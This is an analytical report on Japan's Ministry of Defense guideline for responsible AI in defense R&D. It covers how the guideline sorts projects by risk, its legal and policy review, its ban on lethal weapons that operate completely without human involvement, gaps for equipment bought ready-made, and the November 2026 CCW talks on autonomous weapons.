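# Japan's Ministry of Defense guideline for responsible AI in defense equipment research and development

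## What the guideline is, where it came from and what it is for

On 6 June 2025 Japan's Ministry of Defense issued its first rules for developing defense equipment that uses artificial intelligence (AI). Their English title is *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development of AI-Equipped Defense Systems* (version 1, "the guideline" in this report). AI here means machine learning, which is software that works out its own rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. An AI-equipped system is defense equipment that contains such software. Under the guideline, officials sort development projects by risk and put the riskier ones through a legal and policy review, then a technical review. They reject any project for a lethal weapon that would operate completely without human involvement.

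The Ministry of Defense wrote the guideline, and only its name is on the cover. Press accounts sometimes credit the Acquisition, Technology & Logistics Agency (ATLA) instead, as Gazete Makina's *Japan Requires Human Control for Artificial Intelligence in Defense* does. ATLA is the part of the ministry that develops and buys equipment for the Self-Defense Forces (Japan's military). It hosts the guideline on its website and is its main user, since it runs most of the development work the guideline covers. That work includes research on AI for unmanned aircraft and on an unmanned combat-support vessel, two of the examples in the ministry's summary, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025).

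### The law of war and the dispute over autonomous weapons

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits what the parties to a war may do, regardless of who started it. The principle of distinction requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take steps to spare civilians, from choosing the target to firing.

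Machine learning makes these duties harder to meet because a model's accuracy drops when the data it receives in use differ from its training data, a problem called domain shift. A classifier trained to recognize warships from clear daytime pictures may label a fishing boat in fog as a warship. If a weapon acts on that label, it fails to distinguish between civilian and military targets.

The sharpest dispute concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Journalists usually use the term for weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, but states have not agreed on a definition, partly because it would determine what a ban covers. For example, some drones circle over an area for hours and dive on any radar that starts to transmit. A broad definition would include them because nobody picks the individual radar. A definition limited to weapons with no human involvement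 at all would exclude them, since a person chose the area, the hours and the type of target. A government that has such drones has reason to prefer the narrow definition, while one that wants a far-reaching treaty has reason to prefer the broad one.

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts has led the talks since 2017. It works by consensus, so any state can block a text by objecting. By the time the ministry wrote its guideline, the group had produced two main results. In November 2019 it adopted 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to LAWS and that humans must retain responsibility. In May 2023 it adopted a report with considerations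 for prohibiting and restricting weapons to ensure compliance with that law. Neither is a treaty. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026) that states again failed in November 2026 to agree on opening negotiations for legally binding rules, and that work on a text continues until 2028.

The ministry therefore had no agreed international rule on LAWS to copy into its own procedures. It based its legal and policy conditions on the position Japan set out in a May 2024 working paper.

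### The Political Declaration on military AI

A more practical model came from the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Japan joined in November of that year as one of 46 states, and by December 2024 the number had grown to 58. The declaration is not legally binding. It covers military AI in general, so a program that plans truck routes falls under it as much as one that guides a missile. Its ten measures serve four purposes:

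| Purpose | What endorsing states should do |
| --- | --- |
| Keeping AI under law and command | Have their armed forces adopt the declaration's principles; take steps such as legal reviews, and consider how AI could help protect civilians; have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, weapons included |
| Preparing the people involved | See that personnel take appropriate care; train those who use AI or approve its use, so that they know its limits and do not trust it too readily |
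| Building and testing the systems | Reduce unintended bias; keep data, methods and design open to audit by defense personnel; give each system explicit, well-defined uses; test it across its whole life, and monitor systems that go on learning |
| Containing failures | Build in safeguards to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves |

These are goals, and each state must decide for itself who checks a given project, when, and with which questions. The guideline sets out how Japan does this for research and development.

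The ministry cited the US defense department's 2020 ethical principles and 2022 responsible-AI strategy as precedents, and took the worked examples in the guideline's appendix from a 2023 American toolkit. American practice has since changed. In January 2026 the department issued a new AI strategy memorandum. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary, describes how the memorandum treats oversight steps such as test and evaluation as obstacles that a new board can waive, and redefines responsible AI in ways that depart from the earlier framework of assurance across a system's life. Japan's guideline still rests on that earlier framework. The change does not make the Japanese conditions less sound, but officials in Tokyo can no longer assume that their closest ally means the same thing by "responsible AI".

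### From the 2024 AI strategy to the guideline

The guideline grew directly out of Japanese policy. In July 2024 the ministry published *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024), its first basic policy on the use of AI, which its English documents call the MOD Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The strategy lists seven fields: detecting and identifying targets, gathering and analyzing information, command and control, logistics, unmanned equipment, cybersecurity, and office work. The ministry added that the list was not exhaustive and that, because AI supports human judgment, people must remain involved wherever the forces use it.

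It also explained why it tied its definition of AI to machine learning. Older rule-based programs can do less, but they do not pick up bias from training data and need less elaborate data management, so the new precautions are meant for machine learning. The guideline adopts the same definition and therefore does not cover a missile that follows fixed, hand-written rules, however much the missile does on its own.

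In the strategy's chapter on equipment, the ministry promised its own guidelines for research and development. By then, Japan had made a series of international commitments. It had declared that it had no intention of developing completely autonomous lethal weapons without human involvement, and had endorsed the Political Declaration. The ministry undertook to work out what these commitments meant for people who design equipment.

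The defense ministry took as its starting point the AI Guidelines for Business, which two civilian ministries had issued in April 2024. Those guidelines are voluntary. They describe goals such as safety, fairness and transparency and let companies decide how to meet them. The defense ministry said that not all of their content suits defense, but it copied their advice to developers, including the advice to document data collection, labeling and algorithms so that third parties can verify them as far as possible.

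Tomida Haruka, a ministry official writing in a personal capacity, gave another reason in *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine and Gaza had drawn public attention and debate in the Diet, Japan's parliament. Tomida thought a published policy that acknowledged the risks could calm unnecessary worry and encourage livelier discussion.

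### Two aims, and how they fit together

Defense Minister Gen Nakatani announced the guideline on the morning of its release and named two objectives (*Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025). The guideline should contribute to appropriate risk management across all of the ministry's research and development programs. It should also give predictability to businesses that want to take part in those programs, which the ministry expects will increase the use of AI in equipment.

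The two aims often support each other. Suppose an electronics company with a good image-recognition model is deciding whether to bid for work on an armed drone. If it knows beforehand that reviewers will ask how an operator can intervene and whether anyone can later verify the training data, it can build the controls and keep the records from the start. Without published criteria, it might learn of these demands after two years of work, or see the project stopped on legal grounds. An early refusal also costs the company and the taxpayer less than a late one. Tomida made much the same case before the guideline existed, hoping that it would lower the barriers for private firms by presenting "some metrics" for technology and safety measures. The guideline only partly fulfills that hope, because it contains review questions but no numerical pass marks.

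In other places the aims conflict. Reviewers need to know what data went into a model to judge it, but companies may regard that data as a trade secret. The Japan Times notes that the guideline's effectiveness depends on how much AI data tied to intellectual property companies disclose during development. If the ministry insists on full disclosure, it may lose bidders, but otherwise it will be reviewing systems it only partly understands. Companies also plan best around stable rules, while managing the risks of a fast-moving technology calls for rules that change. And if predictable rules lead to more AI in weapons, the total risk can grow even though each project has become safer.

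The guideline does not rank either aim above the other. It does exclude lethal weapons without human involvement, and no gain in participation can justify an exception. Within that limit, the balance between the two aims depends on how strictly reviewers interpret their questions in each case.

### Why population decline matters

Nakatani mentioned the "rapidly declining population" in the same sentence as new ways of warfare. Population decline has been one of the ministry's reasons for using AI since the start of its AI policy. The Self-Defense Forces recruit from a population of young people that shrinks every year, and the ministry concluded in its 2024 AI strategy that it must use its personnel more efficiently. AI could search satellite images that analysts now go through by hand, forecast which spare parts will run out, or steer a vessel that would otherwise need a crew. It could also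 support tasks that now depend on the experience of long-serving specialists.

Demand has grown since. In August 2026 the ministry listed AI first among nine priorities in its budget request for fiscal 2027, *令和９年度概算要求の概要* (2026), and called for its rapid introduction in command and control. Unmanned equipment came second, which the ministry said was meant to limit casualties and gain a cost advantage.

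The population argument is a strong reason for using AI but a much weaker reason for any particular degree of automation, because oversight needs people too. If one operator supervises one drone, the forces keep a pilot out of danger but save hardly any staff. Having the same operator supervise twenty drones does save staff, but each drone then gets a twentieth of that person's attention. The staff shortage that makes AI attractive therefore also strains the human supervision that the ministry's safeguards depend on. The guideline sets no ratio of operators to machines and leaves that to the review of each design.

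### Legal standing and later versions

In its own words, the guideline is something "that implementers should comply with" when they plan and carry out projects. Implementers are the offices and companies that do the work. The guideline is not a statute, and it sets no fines and creates no offense. The ministry enforces it through control over its own projects, cancelling a proposed system's development if the legal and policy review finds the system ineligible.

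Other passages make the guideline less strict. Because projects take many forms, the ministry lets each one be designed flexibly, using the guideline's ideas "as a guide". For projects already under way in June 2025, it promised only to consider responses case by case, taking into account the guideline's intent and the progress of the work. Some of this flexibility has a technical reason. AI developers often build a rough trial version, let users try it and then change course, and rules written for equipment with a fixed specification would suit such work badly. But the flexibility also makes it hard for an outsider to tell a justified adaptation from an exception made for convenience.

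The ministry also called the guideline a "living document" and promised to update it as appropriate. No second version can be found as of December 2026. Yamaguchi (2026), an analysis published in March, still describes the June 2025 text and the 2024 AI strategy as the foundation of Japan's policy. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ministry revised the strategy in November 2026 and published it as the Defense AI Vision. The new document leaves the legal conformity and responsible use of AI-equipped systems to the relevant rules, which is consistent with version 1 of the guideline remaining in force.

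The detailed review procedures are also missing from the public record. The ministry stated in the guideline that it would set out these procedures and the institutional arrangements separately. It did not promise to publish them, so they may exist only as internal documents. A company can read the questions reviewers will ask, but it cannot learn from public sources how long a review takes, who makes the final decision or whether it can contest a refusal. For a bidder, those points are a large part of the predictability that Nakatani promised.

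## Which projects are covered and how they are classified by risk

Japan's Ministry of Defense guideline covers projects to develop equipment that uses machine learning. It applies from the concept stage, when planners settle what a system should do and how the forces would use it, to the end of research and development. It does not cover the later stages of series production, deployment and operation.

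The guideline "primarily targets prototype projects", in which a developer builds a trial version for testing. The English text is a provisional translation, and the Japanese original uses *gensoku to shite* ("in principle"), a phrase for rules that allow exceptions. A laboratory study of a new image-recognition method would therefore normally fall outside the guideline, even if engineers later used its results in a weapon. The guideline would apply once somebody built the method into a prototype.

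### The ministry's four examples

Japan's Ministry of Defense gave four projects as examples of its AI research in its overview of the guideline. The projects' schedules use Japanese fiscal years, which run from April to March, and show where each project stood when the guideline came out on 6 June 2025.

| Project | Fiscal years | Position on 6 June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-endurance unmanned underwater vehicle | 2019–2024 | Due to have ended in March 2025 |
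| AI for unmanned aircraft | 2022–2027 | In its fourth year |
| Combat-support unmanned surface vessel | 2024–2030 | In its second year |
| Unmanned ground vehicle system | 2025–2027 | In its first year, which had begun nine weeks earlier |

On this schedule, the underwater project ended before the guideline existed. The aircraft and surface-vessel projects were already under way, so the ministry decides case by case how far the guideline applies to them. The overview gives only the fiscal year for the ground-vehicle project, which may have started before or after 6 June, so it is unclear whether the case-by-case treatment applies to it too.

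The Japan Times expected the guideline to cover combat-support drones and ships. That is plausible for the surface vessel, since most of its design and testing still lay ahead. But the legal and policy review normally takes place before a project starts, and the vessel project had already started. If officials hold the review late, they have to judge a concept on which the ministry has already spent money.

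### The classification rule

For each new project, officials first ask whether the AI's output affects a function with destructive capability in the system that contains it. If not, the project is low-risk. If so, it goes to the legal and policy review. The ministry cancels projects that fail this review, classifies those that pass as high-risk, and moves them on to the technical review.

The ministry therefore gives the "high-risk" label only to AI projects that have passed its first review. It cancels the worst proposals before they can be labelled, so a published count of high-risk systems would leave out the projects it had refused.

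The classification also does not depend on how likely or how severe the harm would be. A self-driving army truck that carries no weapon is low-risk even though it could run over a pedestrian, while a device that shoots down drones over empty sea has to go through review. The ministry created the two classes "from the perspective of the LAWS", and other dangers of AI do not affect the classification.

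The test is based on destruction, which is broader than lethality. The guideline's exclusion of weapons without human involvement applies only to lethal force, but a weapon built solely to destroy machines must still go through the legal and policy review. This is sensible, since a gun designed to hit unmanned vehicles can also hit people nearby.

The rule leaves two terms undefined, one of which is "destructive capability". In its budget request for fiscal 2027, the Ministry of Defense asked for 9.7 billion yen, plus a sum to be settled later, to develop an unmanned aircraft that would accompany Japan's next fighter. The unmanned aircraft would deceive and jam the enemy and make decisions autonomously. Jamming disables a radar without physically damaging it. If "destructive" means physical damage, the AI in an aircraft that only jams would be low-risk even though the aircraft is built for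 combat. If disabling a radar counts as destroying it, the project needs both reviews.

The other undefined term is "affect". An AI might steer an armed boat without controlling its gun, but where the boat goes still determines what the gun can reach. On a strict reading, the steering affects the weapon, and so would most of what AI does on any armed vehicle. A looser reading would count only outputs that aim or fire the weapon.

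### What low-risk status means

A low-risk project goes through neither review. Its project office does its own assessment using the checklist for Requirement B, a set of technical questions about operator control, bias, reliability and similar topics. It does this at ordinary progress meetings, as it would for any other project risk. *責任あるAI適用ガイドライン策定の意義* (2025), the Japanese version of the Ministry of Defense's overview, calls this a self-check and describes the risk management as *keibi*, "slight". The English version uses the word "basic".

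This is proportionate for many projects. A program that forecasts demand for spare parts does not need review by legal experts, and requiring it would give small companies a reason to stay away. The checklist also includes a question on compliance with international and domestic law, so the office has to consider the law even though no legal expert has to see its answer.

The classification is the weak point because it determines whether anyone outside the project office reviews the system. The guideline specifies who sits on each of the two reviews but not who classifies a project. If the project office does, no one would later check an over-optimistic answer to the first question.

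A system's risk class can also become outdated. The guideline's text has no step for reclassifying a low-risk project whose purpose changes, and the ministry is now working on equipment that is meant to change purpose. The budget request includes a trial of adding an attack function to modular drones and research on a module that would let unmanned underwater vehicles launch long-range missiles. An underwater vehicle that navigates by AI may be low-risk while it only gathers information, but adding a launcher gives the system containing the AI a destructive function. The launcher may have no AI of its own, so officials would have to classify the vehicle and launcher together to identify the change.

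### Four test cases

Two easy cases come from the ministry's drawing of the ground-vehicle system. The answers for all four cases are this report's interpretations of the rule's wording, not rulings by the ministry.

**A ground vehicle that carries supplies.** Its AI finds a path and avoids obstacles. The vehicle has no weapon, so the project is low-risk.

If a ground vehicle designed to destroy enemy unmanned vehicles uses AI to recognize or aim at them, the AI's output affects a destructive function. The project therefore goes to the legal and policy review, even though the targets are unmanned.

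A small drone might use image recognition to identify armored vehicles and send their coordinates to a missile battery 30 kilometers away. The project is low-risk if the system is only the drone, because the drone contains nothing destructive, but it needs review if the system also includes the data link and the battery.

The two language versions differ on this point. The English rule refers to functions "within the system in which the equipment is included", which suggests something larger than the equipment. The Japanese text has only "within the system", which could mean the drone or the whole network. The English wording therefore supports the stricter result, but the Japanese text is the original.

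The ministry may soon have to settle the question for a real project. It has requested money for a prototype satellite that would use AI in orbit to combine data from other satellites and exchange messages with equipment such as long-range missiles. As described, the satellite itself carries no weapon.

**Command software that proposes targets but contains no weapon** leaves a human commander between the AI and the weapon. The Defense Science and Technology Board's *防衛科学技術委員会レポート（AI）* (2026) gave the American example of Anduril's Lattice software, which merges sensor data into a common picture, proposes targets according to the threat they pose, and passes the resulting decisions on to weapons. The board, whose report does not represent ministry policy, wanted Japan to design and operate AI command systems with the guideline as a precondition, but it did not indicate which risk class they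 belong to. Japan's own project is further complicated because the Joint Staff and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries began designing new command software in fiscal 2024, before the guideline existed.

Software that proposes targets to a commander can be read as affecting a weapon, because "affect" is a broad word and a commander with thirty proposed targets and two minutes to choose will mostly choose from the list. A developer could argue for a narrower reading, in which the software only advises and so affects the commander but no weapon. That reading would also give contractors a reason to split their projects, for example by putting the recognition model in one and the launcher in another. Neither project would contain both AI and a weapon, so neither would reach the legal and policy review, although together they would function as an armed drone.

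The broad reading would leave hardly any project low-risk, because weather forecasts, maps and fuel estimates all feed into an attack sooner or later. Reviewers would then spend their time on harmless software. A workable rule would count an output only when it picks out or ranks particular targets, or selects the weapon to use against them. The drone's recognition model and the command software would then go to review, but the weather forecast would not. This rule would also fit the ministry's reason for having two classes, since the dispute over LAWS is about who selects and attacks targets.

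The same line helps with the supply vehicle, which is harder to classify than it first appeared. In the ministry's drawing, it works alongside scout vehicles, a command post and a vehicle that destroys enemy machines. If the supply vehicle's cameras also report enemy positions to the vehicle that attacks them, its AI is doing part of the targeting and the project should go to review.

### Equipment bought ready-made

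A purchase is not a research and development project, so it does not trigger the guideline's reviews. This exclusion matters more each year because the ministry is buying unmanned equipment quickly. According to its March 2026 slides, the ministry budgeted 100.1 billion yen for such equipment in fiscal 2026 and planned to use it in SHIELD, a layered coastal defense it wanted in place during fiscal 2027.

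In its August 2026 budget request, the Ministry of Defense sought 36.3 billion yen for three types of small attack drones that circle in the air and strike people and vehicles, and 7.6 billion yen for drones that intercept other aircraft. It also wants drones that ships can launch against enemy ships. Larger sums may follow, since the ministry left many amounts open until the government revises its three main security documents at the end of the year. The request does not specify whether these drones use machine learning. Drones without it would fall outside the guideline even if Japan developed them itself.

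The clearest gap is in software. The ministry also requested a decision-support system for the Joint Operations Command, the headquarters set up in March 2025 to direct all the services together. The system would integrate data, help select targets and display the current situation. To get it early, the ministry plans to use existing foreign technology while strengthening Japanese technology. The ministry did not give a price for the system.

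Speed is the main reason. After analyzing the conflict between the US-Israeli side and Iran, in which American forces used AI to select targets, the ministry concluded that the Self-Defense Forces must not fall behind the pace of American decisions (Jiji Press, *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use*, 2026). The government is also considering domestic AI for the forces' command system (Jiji Press, *Japan Mulls Use of Domestic AI in SDF Command System*, 2026).

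This could lead to an odd difference in treatment. If a Japanese company builds a prototype that proposes targets, the project falls under the guideline and, on the broader reading, needs both reviews. If the ministry buys a finished foreign product for the same task, the guideline requires neither. One practical reason to treat purchases differently is that a foreign seller may refuse to disclose its training data, which would leave the ministry unable to answer many of the technical questions. That reason does not apply to the legal and policy review, which concerns how the forces plan to use the equipment. The ministry decides that itself, so officials could carry out this review for a purchase without seeing the seller's code.

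### Other rules for purchases and systems in service

Several other rules concern purchases, but none that the ministry has published replaces the guideline's reviews. In the guideline, the ministry promises not to "introduce" equipment whose use the law forbids. That word covers buying, but the promise comes with no procedure. The principle of human involvement in the ministry's 2024 AI strategy also covers purchased systems, but it has no review process either.

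International law goes further. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which Japan is a party, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether that weapon would be unlawful. The duty therefore applies if Japan acquires a foreign attack drone. It less clearly applies to software that only proposes targets, because states may disagree on whether such software is a weapon or a means of warfare.

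The ministry has one detailed procedure that covers all systems, including equipment, throughout their lives. This is its cybersecurity risk management framework, for which it requested 24.7 billion yen in August 2026. Officials applying it would look for ways to break into a drone's software, so a drone could pass even if it mistook a bus for a troop carrier.

The Defense AI Vision of November 2026 comes closest to filling the gap. The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026) reported that it requires research, development and operational deployment to comply with international humanitarian law and domestic law. 日本時事新聞 adds that the ministry wants to test AI systems before introducing them, then monitor them, re-evaluate them regularly and, where necessary, return to an earlier version. These principles would suit a purchased targeting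 system well. But the Vision leaves AI-equipped systems to "relevant rules", and the only such rules that are public are those for research and development.

Systems already in service depend on the same principles. Under the guideline, developers hand risk management over to the military units once testing has reduced the risks to a level the units can manage. The guideline has no procedure for what happens after the handover, such as when a unit retrains a recognition model on pictures from a new region and the model's error rate changes. The Vision's call for re-evaluation covers such cases, but the ministry has left schedules and responsibilities to an action plan it has yet to draw up.

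## The legal and policy review and the requirement of human involvement

Officials hold the legal and policy review before a project starts to decide whether it may go ahead. At that stage, the project office has only a concept, which describes the planned functions and how the forces expect to use them. The office presents this concept to the body that makes the overall decisions on AI-equipped systems. Japan's Ministry of Defense requires the reviewers to include legal experts and the offices responsible for legal compliance.

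At this point the reviewers can only judge what the project office intends, since it may promise a model that distinguishes soldiers from farmers before anyone has trained one. Officials therefore check Requirement A again at milestones until development ends, and the technical review tests whether the prototype can do what the concept described.

### A-1: compliance with law

Requirement A-1 excludes projects that do not comply with international and domestic law. The Japanese wording is slightly stricter, since it excludes any project for which compliance "cannot be ensured". Reviewers apply the requirement using five questions. One example of a project they could review is a drone that would use image recognition to find and attack landing craft off a beach.

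The reviewers first ask how the concept avoids unnecessary suffering. The rule against such suffering protects soldiers by prohibiting weapons that injure them more than the military purpose requires. For the drone, the answer depends on the warhead and hardly on the AI. The AI would matter if the software aimed a laser at people's eyes, because a CCW protocol bans blinding lasers.

To meet the requirement of distinction, the drone must be able to tell landing craft from ferries and fishing boats and attack only the landing craft. Reviewers have to look at the planned use because there is no numerical pass mark and no model to test yet. A beach that the authorities have cleared of civilian boats poses fewer problems than a working harbor.

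Proportionality is harder for a machine to assess. A model might count the people on a ferry beside a landing craft, but the military value of sinking the craft depends on the commander's plan. The drone concept therefore needs another safeguard against excessive harm, such as leaving the decision to a person or keeping the drone away from civilian traffic.

A drone would do well on the question of precaution if it can break off its attack when the craft turns out to carry evacuees. The last question covers all other applicable law, including the ban on attacking people who are surrendering.

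A weapon that passes legal review can still be misused. The *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on emerging technologies* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) distinguishes unlawful operations from unlawful weapons. If a commander uses the drone to attack a ferry, the attack is illegal, but the drone may still be a lawful weapon.

None of these questions is specific to AI, and the same law applies to an artillery shell. The defense ministry acknowledges this but listed A-1 anyway because compliance with the law has been a focus of the international debate on weapons that use new technology. A-1 therefore creates no new legal duty, but it is useful in practice because a lawyer asks these questions before the ministry commits money.

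### A-2: the wording in Japanese and English

A-2 is a policy condition that excludes "an autonomous weapon with lethal force that operates completely without human involvement". It describes such a weapon as one that lacks appropriate human judgment and cannot operate within a responsible human chain of command. The Japanese original differs from the English translation in several places.

| Japanese | Literal meaning | Official English | Difference |
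| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *ningen no kan'yo ga oyobanai* | that human involvement does not reach | "completely without human involvement" | Only the English has "completely" here |
| *kanzen jiritsu-gata* | fully autonomous | "autonomous" | Only the Japanese has "fully" here |
| *chishisei o yūsuru* | having lethality | "with lethal force" | Little; both concern what the weapon can do |
| *handan ga kaizai sezu* | with no judgment coming in between | "does not involve" judgment | The Japanese suggests a person between the machine and the attack |
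| *un'yō ga kakuho dekinai* | operation cannot be ensured | "cannot be operated" | The Japanese requires assurance, the English only possibility |

The position of "completely" could matter. Under the English wording, pressing the launch button might be enough involvement to take a weapon outside the ban, while the Japanese could be read to require involvement in the attack itself. But this reading is weak, because the foreign ministry's Japanese summary of the working paper uses the phrase both with and without *mattaku* ("at all"), apparently with the same meaning. The difference between "cannot be ensured" and "cannot be operated" matters more in practice, especially for weapons that can lose contact with their operators.

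### A gap between the requirement and the review question

Read literally, the requirement forbids only a weapon that lacks both judgment and a chain of command, so a weapon that has either one is not forbidden. The review question, however, is whether the concept provides both.

| Appropriate human judgment | Responsible chain of command | Requirement, read literally | Review question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
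| Yes | Yes | Not forbidden | Passes |
| No | Yes | Not forbidden | Fails |
| Yes | No | Not forbidden | Fails |
| No | No | Forbidden | Fails |

A commander might order a drone launch through the proper channels and accept responsibility for it, but be unable to predict which vehicles the drones will attack over the next day. The launch has a chain of command but arguably involves no appropriate judgment. In the opposite case, a manufacturer's technician carefully approves every target but has no place in the military command. Both systems could fall outside the literal wording of the ban, but they should fail the review question.

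Japan's working paper closes part of this gap by explaining that proper operation under a responsible chain of command requires commanders and operators to have enough information about the weapon and to be able to exercise appropriate judgment. On that view, the commander who cannot predict the targets does not have a responsible chain of command, so the ban applies as worded. The technician's case remains unresolved. Reviewers can avoid the problem by applying the question as written, because the ministry labeled the questions "criteria". A company that wanted to contest a refusal would probably cite the requirement rather than the question.

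### Where A-2 comes from

The ministry took A-2 almost word for word from the working paper, which Japan submitted on 24 May 2024 after the UN General Assembly asked states for their views on LAWS. Japan listed two classes of autonomous weapons that states should not permit internationally: those that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and those that operate completely without human involvement. The first class became the core of A-1, and the second became A-2. This origin may also explain the gap, because a proposed international ban has to be narrow enough for other governments to accept, while a ministry can set stricter requirements when it screens its own projects.

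Japan conceded in the paper that international humanitarian law does not expressly mention human involvement, but gave several reasons for requiring it. A system that operates without human involvement may not work as its users intend and may harm civilians unexpectedly. The commander or operator responsible for an attack may also be difficult to identify. People have to remain answerable because the law binds the parties to a conflict, not their machines.

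Japan wrote that, "at least in the present moment", such weapons had not necessarily reached the stage of ensuring compliance. Better technology could remove that objection, but it would not by itself solve the problem of responsibility, because even a very accurate machine cannot be put on trial.

### How A-2 applies to particular weapons

The ministry has published no rulings on individual weapons, so the results for these four rest on the wording and on the working paper.

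Japan counts a drone among the weapons at issue in the LAWS debate if, once a person has launched it, it can select and attack targets without further intervention. Japan wants to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of the operation rather than ban all such weapons. An operator who sends the drone to attack landing craft over a closed stretch of sea for thirty minutes has made most of the important choices. Very little human judgment lies behind each strike if the drone may attack any vehicle near a town for twelve hours. Because a person launches them, both drones probably fall outside the ban as literally worded in English, and reviewers have to decide whether the human judgment was "appropriate".

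A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode leaves little time for human approval. A missile flying at 300 meters per second and detected 15 kilometers away arrives in 50 seconds. If twenty arrive together, an operator who has to approve every shot has two and a half seconds per missile. Reviewers could instead accept, as the required human involvement, the commander's judgment in switching the mode on, choosing the sector to defend, and supervising the gun with a means of stopping it. The concept under review would also need to cover how the gun avoids firing on airliners. Many older guns of this type contain no machine learning and so fall outside the guideline.

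Whether a weapon that loses its communications link meets the requirement depends on what it does next. A drone that returns or deactivates itself poses little difficulty, and Japan's paper recommends self-deactivation as one way to limit an operation. If the drone goes on to choose new targets, nobody can correct it. The English wording might still allow this, since the drone *can* operate under command while the link works. The Japanese wording requires that command can be *ensured*, which is doubtful if the enemy can jam the link. This matters for future projects because, as 日本時事新聞 reports, the ministry plans to look for ways to continue unmanned missions when communications fail. Such missions could range from photographing a coast to attacking, and these raise very different concerns.

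An autonomous weapon is not automatically exempt from the ban on lethal weapons because it targets only machines. "Having lethality" describes the weapon, whatever its intended target, so a gun used against unmanned vehicles still counts as lethal. A drone that catches other drones in a net might not. It would then fall outside the ban, but the review question about judgment and command would still apply, since that question does not mention lethality.

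A-2 clearly excludes a lethal system that nobody directs, supervises or answers for, but it does not expressly require a person to approve each strike. Because the wording is "appropriate", reviewers must decide when the judgment must take place, how much the person must know, and how many attacks one decision may cover. They decide this from the system's concept, and the operator's actual controls are tested later under technical condition B-1.

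### Should the standard be stricter?

Japan deliberately chose a flexible standard. It argued in the working paper that autonomous functions under human command can reduce human error, improve compliance with the law and save labor. It also noted that a ban based on the degree of autonomy alone would be difficult because autonomy comes in degrees and technology keeps changing. The need for a fast defense is another reason. In its April 2026 report, the Defense Science and Technology Board found that rapid decisions now determine whether operations succeed, as opponents combine missiles with unmanned systems. If every interception needed its own approval, a large enough attack could overwhelm the people responsible for approving them.

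Critics want a firmer rule. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 non-governmental organizations and academic partners, called for a treaty that ensures "meaningful human control over the use of force" in its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024). The coalition's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) quotes the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who described the autonomous targeting of humans as "a moral line that we must not cross".

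A defender of A-2 can reply that "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate". Japan made a similar point, noting that what counts as meaningful involvement may vary with the weapon and its use. This is a fair answer to the campaign's slogan, but it does not address the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behavior users cannot predict. Reviewers could apply the ban on targeting people without deciding how much human judgment is appropriate.

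The argument from speed does not defeat that ban either. A state could allow automatic fire at missiles and drones, which requires fast reactions, and still forbid machines to select people. The argument from human error is broader, because a good system might misidentify fewer people than a frightened soldier does. Japan's paper gave no figures for this, and the comparison will differ between systems. A lower error rate also would not satisfy someone who objects to machines choosing whom to kill, even when the targets are lawful. One can respond that artillery also kills people whom nobody selected individually, although a person at least chose the place and time of the attack.

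A-2 would be better if it required a person to approve attacks by weapons that target people. This requirement would not apply to missile defense, where the case for speed is strongest. The drawback is that a drone would have to let enemy soldiers pass if jamming cut its link to the operator.

### The CCW conference of November 2026

The ministry described A-2 as Japan's "current policy stance" and promised to consider revising it if international discussions produce new ideas that Japan thinks it should rely on. A revision could make the condition stricter or looser. The ministry does not have this freedom with A-1, since it cannot revise international law by changing a guideline.

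The most important opportunity so far was the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November 2026. Halfway through, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States wanted a non-binding document. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, a draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

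States told the Group of Governmental Experts to draft an instrument by consensus without deciding its legal nature. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. The group must recommend in its 2028 report whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol.

The conference also endorsed elements that the group had agreed in September. These describe LAWS as weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, except when the people planning or carrying out the attack decide its specific target and timing. This description is much wider than A-2's forbidden class and would include many drones that a person launches. The elements call for responsible human command, limits on targets, time and area, and, where feasible, a way to stop the weapon, but they do not ban every weapon they describe.

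Japan took part in the conference, but the conference's published documents contain no record of what the Japanese delegation said. Japan last set out its position in detail in the 2024 paper, which asked for "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules", made by consensus and with technologically advanced states taking part. The outcome fits that position fairly well. 日本時事新聞 defends it, arguing that a treaty without Japan's neighbors would bind Japan and leave their weapons unregulated. But consensus also gave Russia a veto over the word "negotiate", and Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules must now look elsewhere. The ministry could add the agreed limits on targets, time and area to its review questions for A-2 without waiting for 2028.

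### The Defense AI Vision

On 27 November 2026, a week after the conference, the ministry published its Defense AI Vision. The ministry's 2024 AI strategy had called for human involvement. The Vision says that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", which The Straits Times reported as stronger language on oversight.

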